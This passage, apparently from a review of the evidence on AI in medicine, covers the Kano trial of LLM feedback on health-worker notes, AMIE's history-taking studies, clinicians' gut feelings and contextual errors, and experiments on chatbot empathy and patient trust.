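
In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked the advice against more than the notes. Their study took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano from January to May 2025 and included 660 patients and 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas.

Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote up the visit with a diagnosis and a plan for tests and treatment. An LLM commented on this note, and the health worker then wrote a revised version. Neither version affected the patient's care. The patient then saw a physician, who made a fresh assessment and plan and gave the treatment. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms made these conditions plausible.

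The physician rated both of the health worker's notes, usually that evening or the next day, without being told which came first. The physician had examined the patient and seen the test results, so could check the plans against the patient's condition as well as compare them with each other. Because a software error showed physicians the original note first during the opening weeks, the researchers used only the later 491 patients for these ratings.

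Every patient had both notes, so differences between patients or health workers could not distort the comparison. But any improvement could come partly from the second attempt itself, as with the second-opinion group in Everett and colleagues' trial.

In response to the feedback, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

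The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. A needed diagnosis was missing from 43% of the plans both before and after revision. The share with missing drugs fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share with missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The share of plans that could do the most serious harm may have fallen by about a percentage point, though the evidence for that is weak.

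The laboratory results were also mixed. It was the dry season, and only 2.6% of the patients in the malaria comparison had the disease, yet health workers wanted to test 54% of them. With the AI's advice this fell to 50%, compared with 24% for physicians. One of the dropped tests would have been positive. The AI had advised the health worker to treat only if the test was positive, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

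After the AI's feedback, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and one was positive. Testing 27 patients at random would have found about three cases, since 11% of the patients in that comparison had anaemia. The health workers also added 15 tests for urinary infection, and one was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not become more accurate.

The physicians were not a perfect standard either. They also missed nearly all the anaemia, and ordered a test for only 4.5% of patients. That is a good reason to use laboratory tests alongside their opinions. By both measures, the AI made little difference.

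### Why the reviewers disagreed

The researchers then gave a sample of the notes to three academic physicians in Kano with four years of specialist training in family and community medicine. These reviewers, like the panels in Kenya, never met the patients. Two of them rated each case, and they preferred the revised plans. The table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients.

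| Rating | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the original plan | 63% | 93% |
| Error in the revised plan | 48% | 90% |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the on-site physician thought the original plan very harmful or much better or worse than the revised one. There were only 59 cases, so the on-site ratings are imprecise. The two groups of doctors saw similar improvements in the risk of long-term harm. They disagreed most clearly about which plan was better.

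When the researchers read through the cases, high blood pressure seemed to account for much of it. The AI prompted health workers to act on patients' uncontrolled blood pressure, and the academic reviewers gave this a lot of credit, more than the on-site physicians did.

Either group could be right. The reviewers had more training and may have been more aware of what untreated blood pressure does over ten or twenty years. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have known that someone had come about a different problem or would not keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. Following the patients for several years would help, but neither this study nor the Kenyan trial followed them that long.

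A reviewer who has only the notes also tends to judge whether they are consistent, and an LLM is good at making them consistent. If the record gives a high blood pressure reading and the plan ignores it, the AI will point this out, and the reviewer will notice the improvement. But if the health worker never found an important symptom, the original and revised notes can both look complete without it.

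The researchers tested how much these gaps mattered by replacing the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's and running the AI again. Its advice on tests moved closer to what the physician had ordered. But missing facts were only part of the problem, because the AI still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's, compared with 1.3 before.

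The AI suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions. Of those, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. In Kenya, by contrast, reviewers approved of nearly all the red alerts, but these were only the most serious warnings. The reviewers also judged them from the notes, and a panel of on-site physicians might have approved of fewer.

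Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLMs could modestly improve some parts of care, and that record reviews can differ greatly from test results or the judgments of physicians who have met the patient. Their results also make the 2025 error reductions at Penda less certain, because those came from record review alone. But they do not disprove those reductions, because the tools, clinics and health workers were different. The Kano health workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, and would normally have sent 77% of these patients to a physician.

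### Other trials that count outcomes

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes why an AI's benefit to patients is generally hard to measure. Outcomes close to the AI's work, such as the quality of a note, are easy to attribute to it but may matter little to patients. So many other things influence an outcome as important as death that the AI's contribution is hard to isolate.

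Stroke care is a useful comparison because delays there do lasting damage. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that a regional network worked significantly faster after introducing an AI tool, but patients' recovery did not measurably improve. This was a before-and-after study with no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the Kenyan trial.

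AI reduced deaths in at least one randomised trial, which Topol described in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*. The system, which was not an LLM, alerted doctors to patients at high risk, and they usually responded by moving the patient to intensive care. Penda's tool, by contrast, commented on every visit, and most of those patients would have recovered anyway. AI may be more likely to save lives if it singles out the few patients in danger and the hospital has a clear way to help them.

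The next test of an LLM could come from intensive care, where deaths are common enough for a trial to measure an effect on them. *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned trial of advice from ChatGPT-5 for 1,000 patients, and it had not started recruiting in May 2026. According to MedPath, its secondary outcomes include deaths within 90 days and length of stay. If 20% of patients would otherwise die within 90 days, a trial of this size could reliably detect a benefit only if the AI reduced that to about 13%.

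## What do clinicians find out that the record does not contain?

In Kano, a health worker's note could look complete even if nobody had found an important symptom. People who credit clinicians with "context" or "holistic judgement" are partly thinking of such missing facts, but the terms cover two advantages. A clinician may know something the software does not because she has talked to the patient or examined him, or she may have the same facts as the software and weigh them better. An AI could get the missing facts by talking to patients itself, but to match her judgement it would have to reason better about the facts it already has.

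### Patients who look identical to the algorithm

Comparing the accuracy of doctors and software doesn't show whether the doctors know anything extra. Suppose a patient's risk depends on a blood test, which the software has, and on how ill the patient looks, which only the doctor can see. The software uses the blood test precisely, while the doctor uses both, but roughly and not always consistently. The software may then be more accurate, even though the doctor has information that it lacks.

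*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether doctors' decisions add to the information an algorithm has. The test checks whether those decisions still help predict outcomes among patients for whom the algorithm has identical information. If the doctors add nothing, their decisions and the outcomes are independent among these patients.

To check this, a program pairs patients with the same *X* and tosses a coin for each pair. On heads, it swaps the doctors' decisions for the two patients. It then counts the wrong decisions in the shuffled data, and repeats the shuffle 1,000 times. If the doctors had no extra information, their real decisions should be about as good as the shuffled ones. If nearly every shuffle produces more mistakes, the doctors were using something outside *X*.

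Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

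| Who decides | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors, but the researchers also found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Most pairs can't show whether the doctors chose well between the two patients, because the doctors treated both alike or both had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right one in 42 of these pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.

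So the doctors knew something that the score did not include. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. A doctor can ask about them, but they are sometimes also in the patient's drug list, where an LLM could read them. The result therefore proves that doctors had information beyond the score's nine facts, but not that they had information beyond the whole record.

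It also doesn't show how useful that information is, since only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative. A doctor's decision can affect the outcome it is supposed to predict. A patient already in hospital may be more likely to have a procedure, which would make the decision to admit look correct. A different specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

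The pairing method gets harder to use as the algorithm gets more information, because hardly any two patients then have identical records. A hospital could instead pair patients to whom its AI gives the same risk, and check whether its clinicians can still tell them apart. This would directly test whether the clinicians add anything to that particular AI.

### What a gut feeling is worth

Clinicians pick up some things that they can never write down as facts. GPs describe feeling alarmed about a patient before they can say what is wrong. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners’ Gut Feelings* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022), 155 Spanish GPs recorded such feelings straight after visits by 1,487 patients with a new complaint. The GPs felt alarm in 22% of visits and reassurance in 75%.

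Two months later, the records showed a new cancer or other serious disease in 64 of the 1,385 patients the researchers could assess. The GPs had felt a sense of alarm about 38 of these 64 patients (59%) and roughly 270 of the others (21%). Of the patients who had alarmed their GP, 12% had a serious disease, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

GPs' sense of alarm still predicted disease after adjustment for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of visit, and symptoms linked to cancer. The odds of a serious diagnosis within two months were about five times higher when GPs felt alarmed than when they did not. Alarmed GPs may have found more disease partly because they looked harder for it. For example, they referred 52% of these patients to specialists, compared with 32% of the patients they felt reassured about. After six months, when slower diagnoses had been made, the odds were less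 than four times higher.

*Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* pooled four studies and reached a similar figure, with the odds of cancer about four times higher if the GP had recorded a gut feeling.

The evidence is weaker for children. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with a cough. Their gut feeling that something was wrong was associated with pallor, fast breathing, fever and other signs that can be recorded. After the researchers adjusted for these signs, the feeling did not predict whether a child would come back with a worse illness, though it was associated with more antibiotics and referrals. The feeling seems to have been mostly a summary of recordable facts. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also found that clinicians' gut feeling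 was a poor guide to whether a child had a serious bacterial infection, especially when the clinician was a trainee.

An unreliable gut feeling can still be useful if missing an illness would do enough harm. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study of children whom doctors had judged not to be severely ill, six of whom were. Acting on gut feeling might have caught two of the six, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms. That could be acceptable if a false alarm meant a second examination the same evening, but probably not if it meant a hospital admission.

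### When the textbook plan is wrong

A patient's circumstances are easier to study than a feeling, because researchers can script them. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) defines context as everything relevant to a patient's care that lies outside the patient's skin, including money, caring duties, beliefs and the skills needed to follow a treatment. A contextual error is a plan that would suit the disease but not this patient.

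In an earlier experiment by the same team, actors made nearly 400 unannounced visits to 111 US doctors. The actors followed scripts with two hints, one medical and one about the patient's life. In some versions, a doctor who followed up a hint would find a complication that made the usual plan wrong.

| Hidden complication | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Medical | 38% |
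| In the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

The doctors asked about 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. The experiment used only four scenarios and built a trap into each, so these figures are not everyday error rates. But most of the doctors missed what mattered even though they were fully qualified and had the patient in front of them, so access to a patient does not guarantee that a doctor will find out what the record leaves out.

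Recordings of real visits show the same weakness, though it is milder. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,496 visits that patients recorded at six US medical centres for veterans. It looked for signs that something in a patient's life might be interfering with their care, such as missed appointments or diabetes that had become poorly controlled. Clinicians followed up 55% of these signs with a question, and found a relevant circumstance in 57% of the cases where they asked. Patients volunteered another 821 circumstances.

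Clinicians did not ask about the other 3,100 or so signs. If those signs pointed to a circumstance as often as the ones clinicians did ask about, about 950 circumstances went undiscovered. The true number is probably lower, since clinicians presumably ask when they suspect something.

Once clinicians knew of a circumstance, they adapted the plan to it in 67% of cases, and in 72% after the team started giving them feedback. The original problem later improved in 73% of cases with an adapted plan and 46% of those without. The 2013 study, also at veterans' clinics, found nearly the same rates, 71% and 46%. Neither comparison was randomised, so some of the gap may exist because the circumstances that are easiest to plan around are also the easiest to overcome.

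The record rarely reveals an error of this kind. Suppose a patient's diabetes has worsened because he can no longer afford his insulin, and the doctor raises the dose. The note will describe a reasonable response to high blood sugar, and an AI that checks it will find nothing wrong. Doctors also sometimes record examination steps they didn't perform. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, studies with undercover actors found that this was true of nearly a third of the examination steps in doctors' notes.

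Software could still help, because many of the warning signs are in the record even if the explanation isn't. In the 2013 study, trainee doctors asked about only 17% of missed appointments and 9% of missed tests. An AI could flag every missed appointment and test before the visit, but someone would then have to ask the patient why they missed it.

### Getting the facts out of a person

Most people have no training in what to tell a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when people consult a chatbot instead. Their Oxford-led trial asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in written scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling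 an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often and were better at naming a condition.

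Relevant conditions were missed at two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases, partly because they never received the necessary facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out something important. The participants' final answers then included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations had. The models typically offered about two possibilities, and a third of all those offered were right, but participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

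The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill and could report only what was in the scenario. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict well which conversations would go wrong. This is a reason for caution about the Madrid copilot study, in which GPT-4o played the patients, and Microsoft's benchmark, in which an LLM supplied the findings.

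What a conversation about symptoms reveals depends a lot on who leads it. *SymptomAI*, by two Google researchers (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), describes a study in which 13,917 people each discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of an AI built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four versions asked follow-up questions, and the fifth let the user lead. All four were more likely than the fifth to list the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a health care provider.

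Clinicians who read the conversations compared three lists of diagnoses, one by the AI and two by other clinicians, and ranked the AI's first in 53% of cases. They could not ask the patient any questions, so the comparison favours the AI's interpretation of the facts but does not show that it collects them better than a clinician would.

### An AI that takes the history

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) collects facts itself by questioning the patient. During the conversation, it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes the information it has collected and asks the patient for corrections.

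In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE took only the history and left individual advice to a physician who reviewed the case afterwards. Across 60 simulated cases, AMIE asked about all the important warning symptoms 64% of the time, compared with 40% and 52% for two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. It still missed at least one warning symptom in about a third of cases.

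*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports AMIE's first test in a working clinic, in 2025 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital from the o1 study. AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 models, chatted by text with 100 patients up to five days before their urgent appointments. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, but stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one.

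The researchers established each patient's final diagnosis from the record eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, placed it in the top three for 75% and ranked it first for 56%. But no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so the list was often compared with a clinician's best judgement. The clinicians had received the list before they saw the patient, and if it swayed them, it would seem more accurate than it was. Its accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the cases that a test had confirmed.

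AMIE also uncovered errors in the record. Two further patients turned out to want help with something other than the complaint in their chart, one with a pregnancy concern and the other with a mental health concern. Both had to leave the study because it excluded those subjects. Clinicians who read the transcripts said their visits shifted from collecting facts to checking them. But in 27% of the surveys clinicians returned, they had not had a chance to read anything AMIE produced.

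The study had no comparison group, and its patients were easier to interview than many patients are. They all already belonged to the practice, spoke English as their main language and used a computer. Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies. Google has since begun a randomised study of its conversational AI with the US virtual care company Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

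A text chat also misses whatever the patient doesn't mention, such as a limp or laboured breathing. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a video version with three parts that run at the same time. One talks with the patient, one plans the next questions, and one checks the video and sound for signs of illness. Actors played the patients in 100 cases. Independent physicians rated the video version about as highly as ten primary care doctors on diagnosis and history-taking, and higher on bringing out physical signs and guiding the patient through an examination.

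This weakens the argument that only a clinician can notice how a patient looks. But actors can't fake a heart murmur or a swollen liver, so the study left out conditions that depend on such signs. In separate automated tests, the system sometimes misperceived what was on the screen.

### With the same facts, who plans better?

Many doctors think their advantage over AI comes after the diagnosis. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that AI is good at diagnosis because diagnosis is largely pattern matching, whereas treatment decisions require setting priorities for a particular person.

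*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre lump in the lung, found by chance on a scan. The best plan may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return, or repeated scans for one who has little time to live. The paper is the full report of a trial in which 92 doctors planned care for five patients described in writing. Everyone got the same facts, so the trial compared judgement, not access to information.

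| Who answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual references | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

Doctors with GPT-4 also scored 6.2 points higher than unassisted doctors on the questions that depended on the particular patient's situation. GPT-4 alone outscored the unassisted doctors too, but that lead rests on 25 answers and could just about be due to chance. Still, the results contain no evidence that doctors weigh treatment options better than GPT-4, which is an old model.

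The scoring probably overstates GPT-4's performance, because it gave credit for good suggestions and did not penalize bad ones. After adjusting for answer length, the doctors' gain from using GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. Severe potential harm was about equally common with and without GPT-4. Google reports that in a newer comparison with patient actors, its AMIE system matched 21 primary care doctors on treatment planning overall and followed guidelines more closely.

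In the Boston clinic, physicians who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans and the clinicians' as similarly safe and appropriate, but rated the clinicians' as more practical and better value for money. Access to information could explain much of this difference. AMIE planned from the chat alone, without the clinic's records, while the clinicians could examine the patient and knew what their clinic could arrange. AMIE may also have been poor at judging which tests were worth their cost. The study can't separate these two explanations, but a future one could by giving AMIE the clinician's findings before it writes the plan. In Kano, where Abaluck and colleagues did something similar, missing facts explained only part of the AI's disagreements with physicians.

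Clinicians did not always show good judgement when they had the facts, either. *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a pilot for the experiment with actors, found that every medical error happened because the clinician never obtained the crucial fact, but 56% of contextual errors happened because the clinician failed to build the crucial information into the plan.

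On this evidence, clinicians' advantage comes mainly from access to information that the record lacks. They can examine patients by touch and ask why someone stopped taking a drug, though AI can now ask that question too and watch the patient answer on video. The case that clinicians have better judgement is weaker, since doctors did no better than GPT-4 when both had the same facts on paper. A clinician who has heard that a patient can't afford their insulin may still need a reminder to change the prescription, and an AI that listens to the visit could give one.

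## What does a patient get from a clinician besides the diagnosis?

Medical bodies also say that clinicians offer patients a relationship of trust, in addition to information and judgement. A patient may want kindness, a say in what happens next, and somebody to hold responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly by asking people to rate written messages, and AI does better in these ratings than many doctors expected.

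### Rating written replies

A 2019 review that Topol led for the British government described empathy and compassion as human skills that AI could not replicate. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence against this in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers, and put each one to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Health professionals compared the chatbot's replies with the doctors' without knowing who had written them, and preferred the chatbot's 78.6% of the time. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

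In a comparison of replies from doctors and a chatbot, one person had splashed bleach in their eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied that they would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot's reply expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and listed the signs that would need urgent care. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52, so the raters were partly comparing a full answer with a short one given as a favour. The raters also co-wrote the paper.

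Later studies mostly agree. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, 13 of which favoured AI. They could pool 13 of the 15, all of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and in these the chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference that size, a reader would find the chatbot's reply more empathic about 73% of the time. In a newer but smaller review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 standard deviations in favour of AI. The review found no randomised trials and no studies that followed patients' trust over time.

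Only one of the 15 studies behind this average used a validated empathy questionnaire. In that study, the chatbot led by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Clinicians answered their own patients with access to their records in only two studies. The AI's lead was smaller than average in one of these, and in the other, physicians who rated the replies preferred the dermatologists'. The length of the answers also matters. In a study of breast reconstruction questions, ChatGPT's full answers beat the surgical team's, but its brief answers did not beat them significantly.

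Newer AI models are not necessarily more empathetic. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, assessors judged replies to Reddit questions on ten criteria. More than 90% of the empathy ratings were favourable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with a smaller share for the newer GPT-5 and a much smaller share for doctors.

Raters can judge whether a message sounds kind and makes sense, but not whether its writer would notice that a frightened patient had stopped listening, or would ring back with the test result. None of Howcroft's 15 studies used ratings from the person who had asked the question. Hiding whether a chatbot or a person wrote a reply doesn't always work. Evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, recognised the chatbot's replies at least 98.6% of the time, but the clinicians in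 *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a study of psychological advice, did no better than chance.

A single reply also can't show whether the kindness loses its effect with repetition. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three LLMs scored 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for people with a background in psychology. The LLMs earned those scores largely by following a formula. A patient may find one such message comforting but not the same sympathetic opening every week.

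### The same words under another name

Patients will usually know, or should know, whether an AI is answering them. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested the effect of a reply's wording separately from the effect of who was said to have written it. Each participant saw one of 65 questions from Ayers's study, with either the doctor's or the chatbot's reply and a true or false label saying who wrote it. The 1,454 people in the analysis rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

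| Supposed author | Chatbot's words | Doctor's words |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 2.33 |

Replies written by the chatbot scored about one point higher than replies written by doctors, and labeling a reply as a doctor's rather than the chatbot's added about a third of a point. AI text that people believed a doctor had written scored highest, but a hospital that tells patients about the AI can't reproduce that. When both replies were labeled correctly, the chatbot's still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58. The label groups may not be perfectly comparable, because the researchers excluded about 1,000 recruits, including those who misremembered the supposed author, and the groups with the chatbot label ended up half the size of the others.

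In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 participants the same medical advice but attributed it to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. In the first of two experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, and the joint label lowered them just as much. In the second, participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. These results suggest that a doctor's supervision may not reassure patients about AI advice.

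These effects are small, and other things matter more. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment from June 2026, found that people gave advice more credit if it came from a nurse, but cared more about whether it matched their intuition. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found that more than three quarters of 1,455 respondents were satisfied with the replies, whoever the author was.

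Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a sympathetic message came from a human or an AI, and labelled the source truthfully. In one of their four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human reply 58% of the time, yet they rated the messages from ChatGPT-4o as more empathic and felt more heard by them. About a quarter of participants mostly chose the AI. The human writers were strangers whom the researchers had recruited online, so the study doesn't show how an AI would compare with a GP the patient has known for ten years.

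Not every patient prefers human company, and a preference for it doesn't show that a human does the job better. An AI is available at any hour without a wait. In Ruben's study, coders who didn't know who had written each reply rated how hurried it seemed, and the doctors' replies scored 2.42 out of 3 while the chatbot's scored 1.11. The doctors were unpaid volunteers on a forum and may well be less hurried in their own clinics, but clinics are hurried places too. If a patient gets seven minutes with a doctor who is looking at a screen, AI should be compared with that appointment, not with an ideal consultation.

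### Can a clinician's manner change symptoms?

Kindness is worth having for its own sake, and some doctors claim it is also part of the treatment. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) divides a good bedside manner into competence and warmth, and reviews experiments in which this manner changed how patients fared.

In the best-known trial, published in 2008, Kaptchuk and colleagues studied 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a painful and often chronic condition. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two had sham acupuncture, with needles that never pierce the skin, twice a week for three weeks. Quilty and Conboy (2012) explain in *Relationship of treatment beliefs to subject blinding* that the sham treatment was used to isolate the effect of the relationship between practitioner and patient. The practitioner kept conversation to a minimum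 with one group, but began with a long, warm talk about the illness with the other and expressed confidence in the treatment. After three weeks, 28% of the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those with the businesslike practitioner and 62% of those with the warm one.

The practitioner's manner added 18 percentage points, slightly more than sham needles and brief contact had added compared with waiting alone. But patients reported their own relief, and some may have overstated it to please a practitioner they liked.

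An allergy experiment avoided this problem by measuring the skin. A provider pricked the arms of 164 volunteers with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and then applied a cream with no active ingredient. *Placebo and the law of identification* reports that the provider told some volunteers the cream would calm the reaction and told others it would make the reaction worse. Their skin tended to react accordingly. The prediction had a larger effect when the provider acted warmly and competently, and no effect when the provider was cold and clumsy.

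A doctor's manner also affects whether patients take their medicine. In a 2009 review, Haskard Zolnierek and DiMatteo found that patients whose doctors communicate poorly have a 19% higher risk of not following treatment. That figure comes from observed differences between doctors. In the experiments they pooled, training doctors in communication multiplied the odds that patients followed treatment by 1.62.

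The evidence from everyday care is more modest. *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package* compares the benefits of better communication with those of many drugs, but adds that researchers have tested few training programmes for their effect on patients' health. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* found that patients who rated their GP as more empathic reported more improvement in their symptoms. This may be because patients who are getting better think more kindly of their doctor. The link was as strong by telephone as face to face, which suggests that physical presence is not essential.

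The experiments on manner all used people, so they leave open whether an AI could have the same effect. A chatbot can supply warm words and a confident forecast, but if the benefit depends on believing that someone competent cares, the AI label might weaken it. A trial could test this by giving patients the same treatment with an explanation from either an AI or a clinician, truthfully labelled, and measuring symptoms some weeks later.

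### Telling an AI, and trusting a doctor who uses one

Patients sometimes hide things that a diagnosis depends on, such as how much they drink, and they may be more honest with a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, 239 people talked to an on-screen figure that asked about their health and feelings. Those who thought a computer controlled the figure were less afraid to disclose things than those who thought a person did, and observers judged them more open. Talking can also bring relief in itself. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether or not they believed their partner was human.

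Patients may disclose more to an AI than to a clinician and still describe their symptoms badly. In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, people often left important symptoms out of their first message to a chatbot, for reasons unrelated to shame.

People think slightly less of doctors who use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for a family doctor that differed only in a line about AI.

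| AI in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Would book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| For administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| For diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| For treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every score fell even when the doctor used AI for paperwork, though this might give the doctor more time to look at the patient. But the doctor was hypothetical, and people who have known their own doctor for years may not mind if that doctor uses AI.

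In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI assistant agrees or disagrees with their doctor. Each of 135 US adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and then offered to consult the assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants saw the medical advice as more uncertain, which lowered their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible, but the doctor seemed lazier to them.

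The finding about laziness needs caution. This report follows the paper's abstract, but the university's own account, Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, attributes the finding to disagreement instead. A larger problem is that Dr. Alex was also an LLM, and the effects depended on how human it seemed to the participant, so the experiment is weak evidence about real doctors. The researchers' advice to explain why the AI might disagree is still sensible. For instance, its data may come mostly from people unlike the patient.

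### Whose priorities decide?

A doctor often has to act before the diagnosis is certain, and the right action depends on what the patient minds most. Suppose tests have left a 3% chance of a serious disease, and only another, unpleasant test can settle it. One patient thinks missing the disease would be 49 times as bad as having the test for nothing. Another, who is tired of hospitals, thinks it would be 19 times as bad. At a 3% chance, the test is worth having only if missing the disease would be more than about 32 times as bad, so it makes sense for the first patient but not the second.

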